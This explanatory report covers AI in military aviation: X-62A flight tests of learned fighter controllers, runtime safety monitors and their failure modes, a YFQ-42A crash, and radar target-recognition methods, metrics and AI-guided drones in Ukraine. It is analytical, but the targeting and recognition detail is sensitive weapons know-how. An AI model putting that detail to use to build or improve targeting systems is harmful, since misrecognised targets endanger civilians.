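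These flights answered the objection that the skill shown in AlphaDogfight might exist only in a simulator. They give little evidence of whether the software fights better than a pilot, because DARPA and the Air Force never published a score.

### Dodging missiles and using live sensors

The X-62A's next combat task was to evade a missile. In a project called Have Remy, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin trained software to do this in 2025 and made the results public in February 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the software trained on billions of simulated missions in hours. According to Aerospace America, the engineers trained dozens of controllers in simple, randomised simulations and promoted the best to more realistic ones. At least five reached the final stage, which was about half a dozen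 flights over California in autumn 2025.

In the air, the crew chose a controller and a scenario on a tablet, then gave the controller command of the aircraft. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that a simulated warning arrived and the jet manoeuvred with no action by the pilot. The crew took back control when the jet had dodged the simulated missile or been "hit" by it, or when the software exceeded a safety limit.

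The jet mostly did what a fighter pilot would expect, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. But once, when the jet had to go left, one controller banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats against their straps. One flight is not enough to tell whether this was a good tactic that human pilots avoid because it is unpleasant, or a behavior that suited only the simulated missile.

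The project's participants told Aerospace America that evasion was impossible in some scenarios and that they were testing whether skills carry over from simulation to flight, not how many missiles the jet could dodge. They all judged that the skills did carry over. Lockheed Martin said the same in its statement and reported more than 100 test points, but neither account includes the share of missiles evaded or how often the crew had to step in. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the training method than for trusting any one of the controllers in combat.

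Two further programmes on the X-62A followed in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, software steered the jet towards real aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor, which detects other aircraft by their heat. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that it made 27 intercepts in eight flights. The software had to work from an imperfect sensor, which removed one of AlphaDogfight's advantages, but it did not have to tell an enemy from an airliner. The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested an outside supplier's controller together with "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users have set, as Kohler (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned controller was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, under human supervision.

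### The runtime monitor

All these flights had a human in the cockpit who could take over. A collaborative combat aircraft has no pilot on board, so another program must be able to take over. A runtime monitor is a simple, checkable program that checks a complex controller's behaviour and overrides it before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. The system has three parts: the learned controller, which nobody has to trust; a backup controller that flies one simple manoeuvre, such as a level turn; and a switch between them.

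The switch cannot wait until the aircraft breaks a limit, because by then it may be too late to recover. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, an Air Force Research Laboratory tutorial, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. A common design for the switch therefore looks ahead, many times a second:

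1. It takes the command that the learned controller has requested and predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later.
2. From that point it simulates the backup manoeuvre to the end.
3. If the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and finishes in a state it can hold indefinitely, such as a level circle, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the backup takes over at once, while its manoeuvre still works.

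As long as the predictions are right, the aircraft always has a safe escape manoeuvre, however badly the learned controller behaves. Civil aviation requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flying to reach that total. Flight testing therefore cannot realistically prove that a large neural network meets the requirement. A monitor with one backup manoeuvre is much easier to check, and engineers need not repeat the work when someone retrains the controller.

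Even the backup controller need not be fully trustworthy. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used neural networks for both the main and backup controllers, and the system accepted a new plan only after checking it in flight. When no new plan passed, the aircraft followed the last plan that had passed. In simulation, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

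### Limiting a command instead of replacing it

A switch has only two settings, so an aircraft near a limit can jerk back and forth between its two controllers. A gentler design changes the requested command as little as possible. It needs a number h, the safety margin, which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the edge. At every instant the monitor solves a small problem:

choose the command u closest to the requested command, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

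Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. Engineers call h a control barrier function. The rule lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large and only slowly when it is small. At h = 0 the margin must not shrink, so the aircraft never crosses the edge. For example, if α(h) is 0.5h, a margin of 200 metres may shrink by up to 100 metres a second, but a margin of 20 metres by only 10 metres a second.

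Braking behind another aircraft shows how to choose h. Suppose an uncrewed jet is closing on an aircraft ahead at 100 metres per second and can reduce that speed by 10 metres per second every second. (A real jet would more often turn away, but braking keeps the arithmetic short.) The distance it needs to stop closing is

100² ÷ (2 × 10) = 500 metres

If the monitor and the controls take half a second to respond, the jet travels another 50 metres before they do. Engineers might add 150 metres to allow for errors. A monitor that works as a switch therefore has to act at 700 metres, while the gap still looks large.

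The obvious choice for h, the distance minus 150 metres, doesn't work. Brakes change the jet's speed at once but its distance only later, so at any given instant no braking command can satisfy the rule. The margin has to include the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a) − vT − m

where d is the distance to the other aircraft, v the closing speed, a the greatest braking, T the delay and m the extra margin. At 100 metres per second this comes to d − 700. With α(h) = 0.5h, the monitor would leave the jet alone down to 900 metres. If the jet were still closing at full speed at 800 metres, the rule would demand about half the available braking, and at 700 metres nearly all of it. The barrier version starts earlier than the switch and brakes more gently.

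Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report the first flights of a monitor from this family on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft, the X-62A. Their version, called Guardrails, avoids solving an optimisation problem in flight. It simulates a level 180-degree turn, finds the smallest margin along the way, and mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

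command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is near zero when the margin is large and rises to one as the margin shrinks to zero. In September 2024, over five flights and 14 tests, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. In one test, the monitor held the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed at both limits. In another, it flew the jet along an invisible boundary while the pilot tried to roll across it.

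All 14 tests succeeded by the team's criteria, but the flights also revealed problems that a proof about a model does not cover. The monitor capped its commands at 4 g, but the measured force exceeded that by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the team's equations assume. The jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing at an altitude limit, and the monitor stepped in earlier than necessary near the floor. None of this was dangerous at 18,700 feet. A human flew the jet, so the flights did not test the monitor against a learned controller, which might find weaknesses that a pilot would not think to test for. Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding other aircraft, the ability a wingman needs most, to future work.

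Specialists disagree about whether switches or barrier methods are better. Hobbs and colleagues associate switches with jerky behaviour and recommend barrier methods for smoothness, though these need more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds rapid back-and-forth commands in barrier methods too, and favours a switch where computing power and time are limited. The argument for a switch has some force for a small, cheap jet.

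### A relative with a service record

Fighter pilots already fly with a switching monitor, with the human pilot as the "untrusted controller". The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in 2014, compares the jet's predicted recovery path with a stored terrain map. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

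Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system took over and levelled the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force has credited it with more saves since.

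Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. They put not interfering ahead of preventing collisions because the system cannot protect pilots who switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do that. A 1995 study tested how late the system could act. Pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers concluded that pilots would not find a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system also does not intervene during landing and refuelling, and pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

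Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98% but do not define what counts as a failure. That rate would be good for a backup to a trained pilot who rarely needs it, but poor for the only protection on an aircraft whose controller often makes mistakes. The ground is also unusually easy to avoid because it does not move and can be mapped, whereas another aircraft may turn at any moment.

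### Where a monitor can fail

The braking example assumed the monitor had the right numbers. The table shows what happens to the same monitor when one of them is wrong. The jet's true closing speed is 100 metres per second in every row.

| What is wrong | Monitor acts at | Jet needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 m | 550 m | 150 m to spare |
| Sensor reads closing speed as 90 m/s | 600 m | 550 m | 50 m to spare |
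| Sensor reads closing speed as 80 m/s | 510 m | 550 m | Collision |
| Jet can brake at only 8 m/s² | 700 m | 675 m | 25 m to spare |
| Jet can brake at only 7 m/s² | 700 m | 764 m | Collision |

The extra 150 metres is enough to cover a 10% error in speed but not a 20% error. The monitor would still indicate no problem, because its calculations would use the wrong speed. Designers can add checks for missing or implausible readings, and Auto GCAS does not act if a system it depends on has failed. Such checks detect a failed sensor much more easily than a slightly inaccurate one. Larger margins also help, but they make the aircraft less useful.

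Formation flying poses a different problem, because one jet's escape manoeuvre can endanger another jet. If three jets are flying side by side and the left one drifts towards the middle one, the middle jet's monitor moves it right, towards the third. The third jet's monitor will then be wrong if its calculation assumed that the middle jet would fly straight. Monitors inside a single aircraft can conflict in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that deal with the most urgent danger first, so a jet may cross into forbidden airspace to avoid the ground. A single monitor that weighs all the limits together can find better escapes, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

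Margins also cause problems in formation flight. The example monitor requires 150 metres of separation even when the aircraft are not closing, but the tutorial's own wingman example uses a limit of 30 metres. To allow aircraft to fly that close, engineers would have to cut the allowance for errors by four fifths, at the distances where errors matter most.

In combat, a monitor's limits can conflict with what a jet must do to survive, and better engineering cannot remove that conflict. A jet with a missile behind it may need to dive below its altitude floor or turn harder than its limit allows. The strange push in the Have Remy flights produced negative g, which fell outside the 0.2 to 4 g limits used in the Guardrails tests. Those limits protected a human body. A collaborative combat aircraft carries no one, so its designers can set the limits by what the airframe can bear. They still have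 to decide whether a jet about to be shot down may take a 20% risk of hitting the ground, and whether the answer changes with a crewed fighter nearby. Someone has to make that decision before the flight, because a monitor only enforces the limits it has.

### The crash of a YFQ-42A

Conventional software can also be dangerous, so it needs checking as well as learned software. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) places this autopilot in the flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission software that people call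 the "AI pilot".

Weight and balance determine how an aircraft responds to its controls. The same movement of the tail turns a light jet more sharply than a heavy one, and a jet whose weight sits too far back can become unstable. An autopilot that uses the wrong weight or balance figures can therefore give commands that don't suit the aircraft.

In an interview for *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, said its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot for fighter-like flying, and the new one had made only about 43 flights. One loss in 43 is a little over 2%, but with so few flights the true rate could be many times lower or several times higher. The old autopilot's record could not show that the new one was reliable,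 because the two do different jobs.

Flight tests resumed in May after a software correction and a pause of about six weeks. In Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, Colonel Helfrich argued that the episode vindicated the Air Force's decision to accept risk in testing to avoid it in operations. This is a sensible reason to accept the loss of a prototype over a desert, but it depends on testing continuing long enough to find the remaining faults, and the faster production schedule leaves less time for that.

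A monitor might not have saved the aircraft, because there is little height in which to recover just after take-off. If the monitor had taken its weight figure from the same calculation, it would also have predicted the recovery wrongly, much like the example monitor that overestimated the jet's brakes. A monitor therefore needs independent information as well as a separate program.

### Why "too close" is easier to check than "enemy"

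Despite these weaknesses, engineers know what a monitor for distance requires. Radar or satellite positioning can measure the gap, and testers can compare the readings with the true distance to measure the errors. The monitor can use physics to predict the effect of each command and calculate how much braking is enough. The backup manoeuvre increases the distance, whatever caused the danger. If the errors are larger than expected, engineers can add 100 metres to the minimum distance.

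A monitor has much less basis for checking the claim "this is an enemy vehicle" than the claim "there are 700 metres between us". No sensor on the jet measures hostility, and even a correct label of "tank" does not show whose tank it is. The jet also cannot make the claim about the vehicle true by flying differently, as it can with the claim about distance.

A monitor could still enforce a rule such as "no attack if the score is below 0.95". This rule is easy to check and may be worth having, but it tests only the classifier's score, so it would allow an attack on a decoy that the classifier gave 0.99. Raising the threshold helps only if wrong answers usually get lower scores than right ones. A formal proof that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to an image would not show that the answer was right.

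Other limits on weapons are more like the altitude floor. Software can block a missile's release inside a marked area, after an order has expired, or without a human's consent. These rules could prevent an attack on a village marked on the map, but if the classifier labelled a tractor in an unmarked field as a tank, they could not prevent an attack on the tractor.

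## How a recognition system turns sensor data into a target label

A label such as "tank" gives only part of what a pilot needs to know about an object. Detection means finding that something of interest is there. Recognition means assigning it to a class, such as tank or truck. Identification can mean either naming the exact type, such as a T-72, or establishing whose side the object is on.

Sensor data can often show a vehicle's type but rarely which side it belongs to, since opposing armies may use the same vehicle, as Russia and Ukraine do with the T-72. The type also doesn't establish who is using the vehicle or whether attacking it is lawful. A tank's crew may have surrendered, or a farmer may be towing it away for scrap. An ordinary pickup can become a lawful target when soldiers use it to carry ammunition.

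Some systems assign a target only to a broad class, not a specific type. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested software that could only distinguish people from vehicles, and noted that a human operator would still have to assess the threat.

### What each sensor records

| Sensor | What it records | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
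|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Reflected light | Fine detail, colour and painted markings | Needs light and clear air |
| Infrared camera | Heat that objects give off | Works in the dark and shows warm engines | Cloud blocks it, and a cold vehicle can match the ground |
| Synthetic aperture radar | Echoes of its own pulses | Works at night, through cloud and at long range | No colour or markings, and the pulses can reveal the aircraft |

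A radar image of a tank usually shows a few bright spots, where metal surfaces send the pulse straight back, on a grainy background. The grain, called speckle, appears because echoes from many small surfaces inside one image cell reinforce or cancel each other, so even a uniform field looks uneven. Radar also places each echo by its distance. The top of a tower is nearer than its base to an aircraft overhead, so the tower appears to lean towards the aircraft.

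The bright spots depend heavily on the viewing angle because a flat metal plate acts like a mirror. For a radar with a wavelength of three centimetres and a plate one metre wide, the echo falls to almost nothing once the plate turns away by

wavelength ÷ (2 × width) = 0.03 ÷ 2 = 0.015 radians, or about 0.9 degrees

Corners where three plates meet return an echo over a much wider range of angles than a single flat plate does. When a vehicle turns by a few degrees, some bright spots in its image therefore disappear while others stay or appear. Zhou and colleagues point out that these changes make images of one vehicle type vary more and can make different types harder to tell apart. The changes are also why Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 system needed 72 reference images for each vehicle, one for every five degrees of a full circle.

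### One radar image, stage by stage

Suppose the uncrewed jet has made a radar image of one square kilometre of the valley, with about ten million cells. The software first has to discard nearly all of it, a step called prescreening. A single brightness threshold would work badly, since gravel and trees reflect more than wet grass. The usual method, cell averaging, compares each cell with its own surroundings. It averages the brightness of N reference cells nearby, leaving a gap around the tested cell so that a vehicle's own echo does not raise the average. The cell passes if it is brighter than

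N(P^(−1/N) − 1) × the local clutter average

where P is the false alarm probability that the designers accept for each cell.

The formula rests on an assumption about speckle, which is that the chance of a clutter cell exceeding k times the true average is e^(−k). If the software knew the true average, a P of one in 10,000 would require a multiplier of 9.2. It has only an estimate from N cells, which is sometimes too low, so the formula adds a margin. With N = 16,

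16 × (10^(4/16) − 1) = 16 × 0.778 ≈ 12.5

Even if only one cell in 10,000 gives a false alarm, ten million cells give about 1,000. Designers can raise the multiplier to reduce that number, but then the software misses faint targets. To match the 30 false alarms of the 1993 system's first stage with this formula alone, they would need a multiplier of nearly 20, and the software would miss a vehicle 15 times as bright as its surroundings.

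The intended false alarm rate also depends on the reference cells containing only ordinary clutter. Suppose the clutter average is 1 and one of the 16 reference cells contains a second vehicle with a brightness of 100. The average rises to about 7 and the threshold to about 90, so the detector misses a tank with a brightness of 50. One remedy is to rank the reference cells by brightness and use a value from the middle or upper part of the list, which one very bright cell hardly affects. Another problem arises at the edge of a wood or a town, where the window covers more than one kind of ground. A smaller window makes this mixing less likely but has too few cells for a steady average (Zhou et al.).

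The next stage, discrimination, examines a small patch around each candidate. The software can discard a fence post that fills three cells or a barn roof that fills thousands by size alone, but a combine harvester about the size of a target would probably pass.

Classification then assigns a label. Older systems compare the patch with stored images or measure features such as the arrangement of the brightest points, while newer ones use a neural network. Later stages cannot recover a target that an earlier one discarded. If prescreening and discrimination each keep 95% of the tanks that reach them, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of those left, the system finds and correctly labels about 81% of all the tanks.

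### Neural detectors

A neural detector can replace this chain with one trained network. Some designs still propose promising regions first and then label them. Others, including the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series, predict boxes and labels for the whole image in one pass. Zhou and colleagues find that the first kind is typically more accurate but needs more computing. A newer family, DETR, uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the full set of objects directly.

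Training the whole network together has an advantage over the older chain, in which engineers tuned the prescreener without considering what would help the classifier. In a neural detector, an error in the final label changes the parameters used to locate the object as well as those used to classify it.

With cell averaging, an engineer can choose a false alarm probability, such as P = 10⁻⁴, and calculate the threshold, at least for well-behaved clutter. An engineer using a neural detector must instead measure the false alarm rate at a given score threshold, such as 0.5, and the rate may be different over another landscape. Some researchers therefore combine the methods. CFARnet, a network in Zhou and colleagues' survey, is trained under a constraint that keeps its false alarm rate constant.

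### Pretrained models and models that use language

Labelled radar images are scarce because flights are expensive and only specialists can label the images. The field's standard collection, MSTAR, dates from the mid-1990s and has 14,557 images of ten vehicle types. A newer Chinese collection, ATRNet-STAR, has 194,324 images of 40 types, but it is still small compared with the collections of ordinary photographs that companies use to train AI.

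Pretraining reduces the need for labels. Typically, a model first learns from unlabelled radar images by filling in hidden parts, and engineers then train it on a smaller labelled set. Speckle complicates this, since a model that tries to reproduce every cell uses much of its capacity on random grain. One solution is to have it predict how brightness changes across the image instead. Zhou and colleagues report that such radar-specific models are better at detection than larger general models for satellite and aerial images, but that a lack of training data still limits their classification. This is a serious limitation for target recognition, which depends on correct classification.

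A vision-language model connects images with text, so an analyst could in principle ask it whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) adapted such a model, of about seven billion parameters, to radar. They trained it on 3,112 MSTAR images, and it reached 98% accuracy. The 11 classes included a bulldozer and a geometric test object as well as military vehicles.

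That result shows that a general model can learn an unfamiliar kind of image from a few thousand examples, but the test was easy in two ways. The radar looked down at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images, so the views were very similar. Three of the vehicle types were imaged at a site in Alabama and the other eight at one in Florida, so the background could have helped the model narrow down the answer. Ramirez and colleagues warn that mixing the sites may skew the results.

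The model's captions provide less evidence about a target than they appear to. Every BMP-2 image in the training data had the same caption, "BMP-2, a tracked amphibious infantry fighting vehicle". If a new caption includes "tracked", the model may have reproduced the word along with the name, without detecting tracks in the image. A pilot could easily mistake the description for an independent observation.

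### Combining several looks

A jet that circles the valley can record the same object many times. Tracking software links these detections and estimates where the object is and how it is moving. For each new image, it predicts a position, looks for a detection nearby, and corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The weight K is between zero and one. The Kalman filter, a common method, sets K according to how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. If the prediction is uncertain by 10 metres and the measurement by 15, K is 10² ÷ (10² + 15²), or about 0.31. A measurement 10 metres ahead of the prediction then moves the estimate forward by about 3 metres.

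Several looks at the same target can also make its label more certain. Suppose a tank is nine times as likely as a truck to produce the first image. If a second image gives equally strong evidence and its errors are independent of the first's, the two together favour a tank by 81 to 1. A third such image raises this to 729 to 1.

However, the images may not be independent. Random speckle may mislead the software in only one image, but an inflatable decoy looks like a tank in every image. The calculation would still give 729 to 1 for the decoy, even though the later images added almost no evidence. An image from a different angle or another type of sensor helps more than another image from the same position, because it is less likely to repeat the error.

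Tracking can also attach a correct label to the wrong vehicle. If a tank and a lorry pass behind a barn and come out in the opposite order, the tracker may swap their tracks. If an operator had already approved an attack on the tank, the approved track would then follow the lorry.

### Why onboard computing matters

The recognition software has to answer quickly, and it has to run on the aircraft if the data link is slow or jammed. Power, weight and cooling limit the size of the computer, as does cost on a drone that its owners expect to lose.

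Larger models generally performed better in Liezenga and colleagues' tests, so a cheap computer that can run only smaller models tends to give worse recognition. Shrinking the image to save time also tends to make recognition worse. All the models in the tests worked with images of 640 by 640 pixels. If software scales a drone's picture down from 3,840 pixels wide to 640, a tank 60 pixels long becomes 10 pixels long.

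Better engineering recovers some of the loss. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, removed the parts of radar classifiers that contributed least, stored most of the remaining parameters at lower precision, and designed circuits to match. Their models became up to 18.3 times smaller, and the circuits produced an answer up to 68.1 times faster than an ordinary processor and up to 6.4 times faster than a graphics chip. In their tests, the smaller models also kept most of their resistance to deliberately altered images, which compression can weaken even when ordinary accuracy hardly changes.

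### How testers measure performance

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system finds. Neither it nor the false alarm rate shows which classes the system mixes up. For that, testers use a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each label. These results are invented:

| True class | Labelled "tank" | Labelled "truck" | Labelled "clutter" |
|---|---|---|---|
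| 100 tanks | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 trucks | 12 | 80 | 8 |
| 1,000 harmless objects | 20 | 30 | 950 |

If both tanks and trucks count as targets, the system finds 187 of 200, a detection rate of 93.5%. It labels 50 of 1,000 harmless objects as targets, a false alarm rate of 5%. But only 85 of the 117 objects it labels "tank" are tanks, a precision of 73% for tanks. This precision would fall if the valley held more harmless objects.

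Nobody can count all the non-targets in an open landscape, so engineers often report false alarms per square kilometre instead. Another option is average precision, which needs no such count. The tester sorts the detections from highest score to lowest, works out the precision each time the list reaches another real target, and averages the results, with a zero for every target missed. Suppose an image contains four vehicles and the five detections are, in order, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision at the three correct ones is 1, 1 and 0.75. With a zero for the missed vehicle,

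average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 69%

Testers also have to decide when a predicted box around an object counts as correct. They divide the area the predicted and true boxes share by the total area the two cover. A common rule requires this ratio to be at least 50%. A stricter measure averages the results at ten thresholds, from 50% to 95%.

The strict version can penalise errors that hardly matter in the field. Liezenga and colleagues noticed that some models left the gun barrel out of the box they drew around a tank. If the hull is 7 metres long and the barrel extends 2.6 metres beyond it, the overlap from the side is about 73%, so a useful detection fails five of the ten overlap requirements.

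Even so, their results were poor. They ran six versions of YOLO and two of DETR on 3,316 frames of military scenes from France and Norway that none of the models had trained on. The best average precision was 29.3% under the 50% rule. For small objects seen from the air, no model exceeded 10% on the strict measure. By comparison, the best published scores on a standard set of radar ship images rose from 78.8% in 2017 to 99.6% in 2024, according to Zhou and colleagues' survey. The sensors and tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any single cause, but it is a good reason to ask which images were used to produce a high score.

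### When the object belongs to no known class

A closed-set classifier has to choose one of the classes it learned, whatever is in front of the sensor. If it knows only tanks and trucks, it will call a combine harvester one or the other. Its confidence score may give no warning, because of how the software usually calculates it:

score for tank = e^(raw tank value) ÷ the sum of e^(raw value) over all classes

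Only the differences between the raw values affect the scores. Raw values of 2 for tank, 0 for truck and −1 for clutter give a tank score of 84%. Values of −8, −10 and −11 also give 84%, although such low values may mean that the object resembles nothing in the training data.

Open-set methods let a recognition system label an object "unknown". The simplest method rejects any object whose best score is low. That can work for the 1993 system's match scores, which measure similarity to a stored image, but it fails for the harvester, which scored 84%. A better method rejects an object if its features, the numbers a network computes before choosing a label, are far from those of every known class. Zhou and colleagues also describe models that estimate how probable an object's features would be if it belonged to a known class, and training methods that leave room between the known classes for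 unfamiliar objects.

All these methods trade one kind of error for another. A strict limit rejects more harvesters, but it also rejects a tank with branches piled on its turret. Testers can measure this trade-off only with the unfamiliar objects they have collected, and the system may later encounter one that looks more like a tank than any of those. An object labelled "unknown" could also be a new enemy vehicle. Training the network to recognise that vehicle as a new class can make it worse at recognising the old ones.

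### Recognition in weapons today

Recognition software already steers some weapons in the last part of their flight, which is called terminal guidance. In Ukraine it has spread to cheap drones because jamming often cuts the operator's link before the drone reaches its target. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 for small quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

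The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 AI systems in use for strikes. In the process it describes, a neural network finds equipment or people in the video and a human makes the final decision on the target. The software then locks on and follows the target even if the link fails. Following an object is much easier than recognising it, because the software only has to find the patch in each new frame that best matches the previous one. It can do that equally well with a tank or a tractor, so a high hit rate is weak evidence of good recognition.

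Longer-range drones rely more heavily on recognition. According to the ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), an operator flies the drone to an assigned area, where the software takes over, recognises equipment, marks a target and puts the drone into a dive. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, likewise says that one such drone, the Hornet, can select its own target. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement that a human makes the final decision, unless choosing the area counts as choosing the target.

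The best-documented results concern TFL-1, a guidance module that costs $50 to $100 and takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing Le Monde, reports that all of the first 10 test launches hit their targets, but only about half of one brigade's first 20 combat strikes succeeded. A gap that wide would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times, so combat was probably harder than the tests. The figures do not show whether the failures came from recognition, tracking, the airframe or the explosive. An engineer in the same account called reliable performance "extremely difficult", especially for recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

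Larger claims rest on weaker evidence. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate of strikes at 10% to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70% to 80% with it. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not on a controlled trial. A Ukrainian official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* put the rate for manual drones at 30% to 50% and predicted 80% with computer vision. The official's figures imply roughly twice as many hits, while the CSIS figures imply at least four times as many. CSIS also reports that drones can now recognise targets at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, but gives no error rate at either distance.

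Some official percentages measure how much of the work software did, not how often it was right. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that Ukraine's defence minister said software had automated 95% of an engagement in which an interceptor drone shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone. The defence ministry also says that its Avengers software finds 70% of the enemy equipment in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The 70% is a detection rate, but the ministry does not give the false alarm rate, which is needed to interpret it because software that marked every object in the video would find 100% of the equipment.

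The ministry also says that drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but again gives no measured success rate. Russian crews have begun painting vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse the software, so they evidently take it seriously. Euromaidan Press gives no figures on whether the stripes work.

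## Why recognition accuracy falls outside the training conditions

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of experimental recognition software, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (relayed by Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). The software performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

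The test is now five years old, and the public account of it omits the number of images and the accuracy before the change. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders cannot tell which change caused the failure. Newer studies have used stronger networks and changed fewer things at a time, and they still find large losses in accuracy.

### How much of the score comes from the vehicle

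A network can learn from any feature that separates the classes in its training images, even if that feature isn't part of the object. If every tank stood on gravel and every truck on grass, a network could label them all correctly from the ground alone. A network that relied on this shortcut, as researchers call it, would also pass a test on more images from the same two fields, but it would call a tank on grass a truck.

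*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how far shortcuts could explain scores on two collections of radar images, MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image, then trained and tested a modern network, ConvNeXt, on what was left, which in MSTAR was a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Other networks were given either the whole image or only a square around the vehicle.

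| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 10 vehicle types | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 civilian types | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

When a blank square covered the vehicle in MSTAR images, the network still named the right vehicle type in nearly three quarters of them. The square's position explains little of this, since a network that saw only the position scored 5.2%. ATRNet-STAR contrasts its five scenes with MSTAR's single grass field, but even in that one field, the ground around the vehicle helps reveal its type.

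These results show that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but so does the vehicle alone. Because a separate network learned from each kind of image, it remains unclear whether an ordinary network uses the background. Earlier experiments that Shaya reviews suggest that networks use both. When one team removed the ground from the test images, the accuracy of a network trained on whole MSTAR images fell from 98% to 33%. Removing the vehicle instead lowered it to 27%.

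Specialists have known about the problem since 2004, when researchers found that several methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. The problem has not been fully explained because the details of the collection are not public. MSTAR is still the standard test, and Zhou and colleagues describe scores on it as approaching saturation.

### On new ground

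For the last row of the table, the networks were trained on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on images from a factory area, a town and woodland. A network that scored 96.8% on fresh images from the training scenes scored 22.8% on the new scenes. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8%, so the new backgrounds were causing some of the errors. A network trained on the background alone fell from 75.6% in the training scenes to 6.9% in the new ones.

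The background still accounts for only a small part of the loss. Accuracy fell by 74 points, and hiding the background recovered 8 of them. One reason may be that the "vehicle only" images contain a lot of ground. The square is 80 pixels wide and the median vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, so the share of the square outside that box is

1 − 45² ÷ 80² ≈ 68%

The training images also showed 29 of the 40 vehicle types only on sandstone, so the network could not learn which of their features stay the same when the ground changes.

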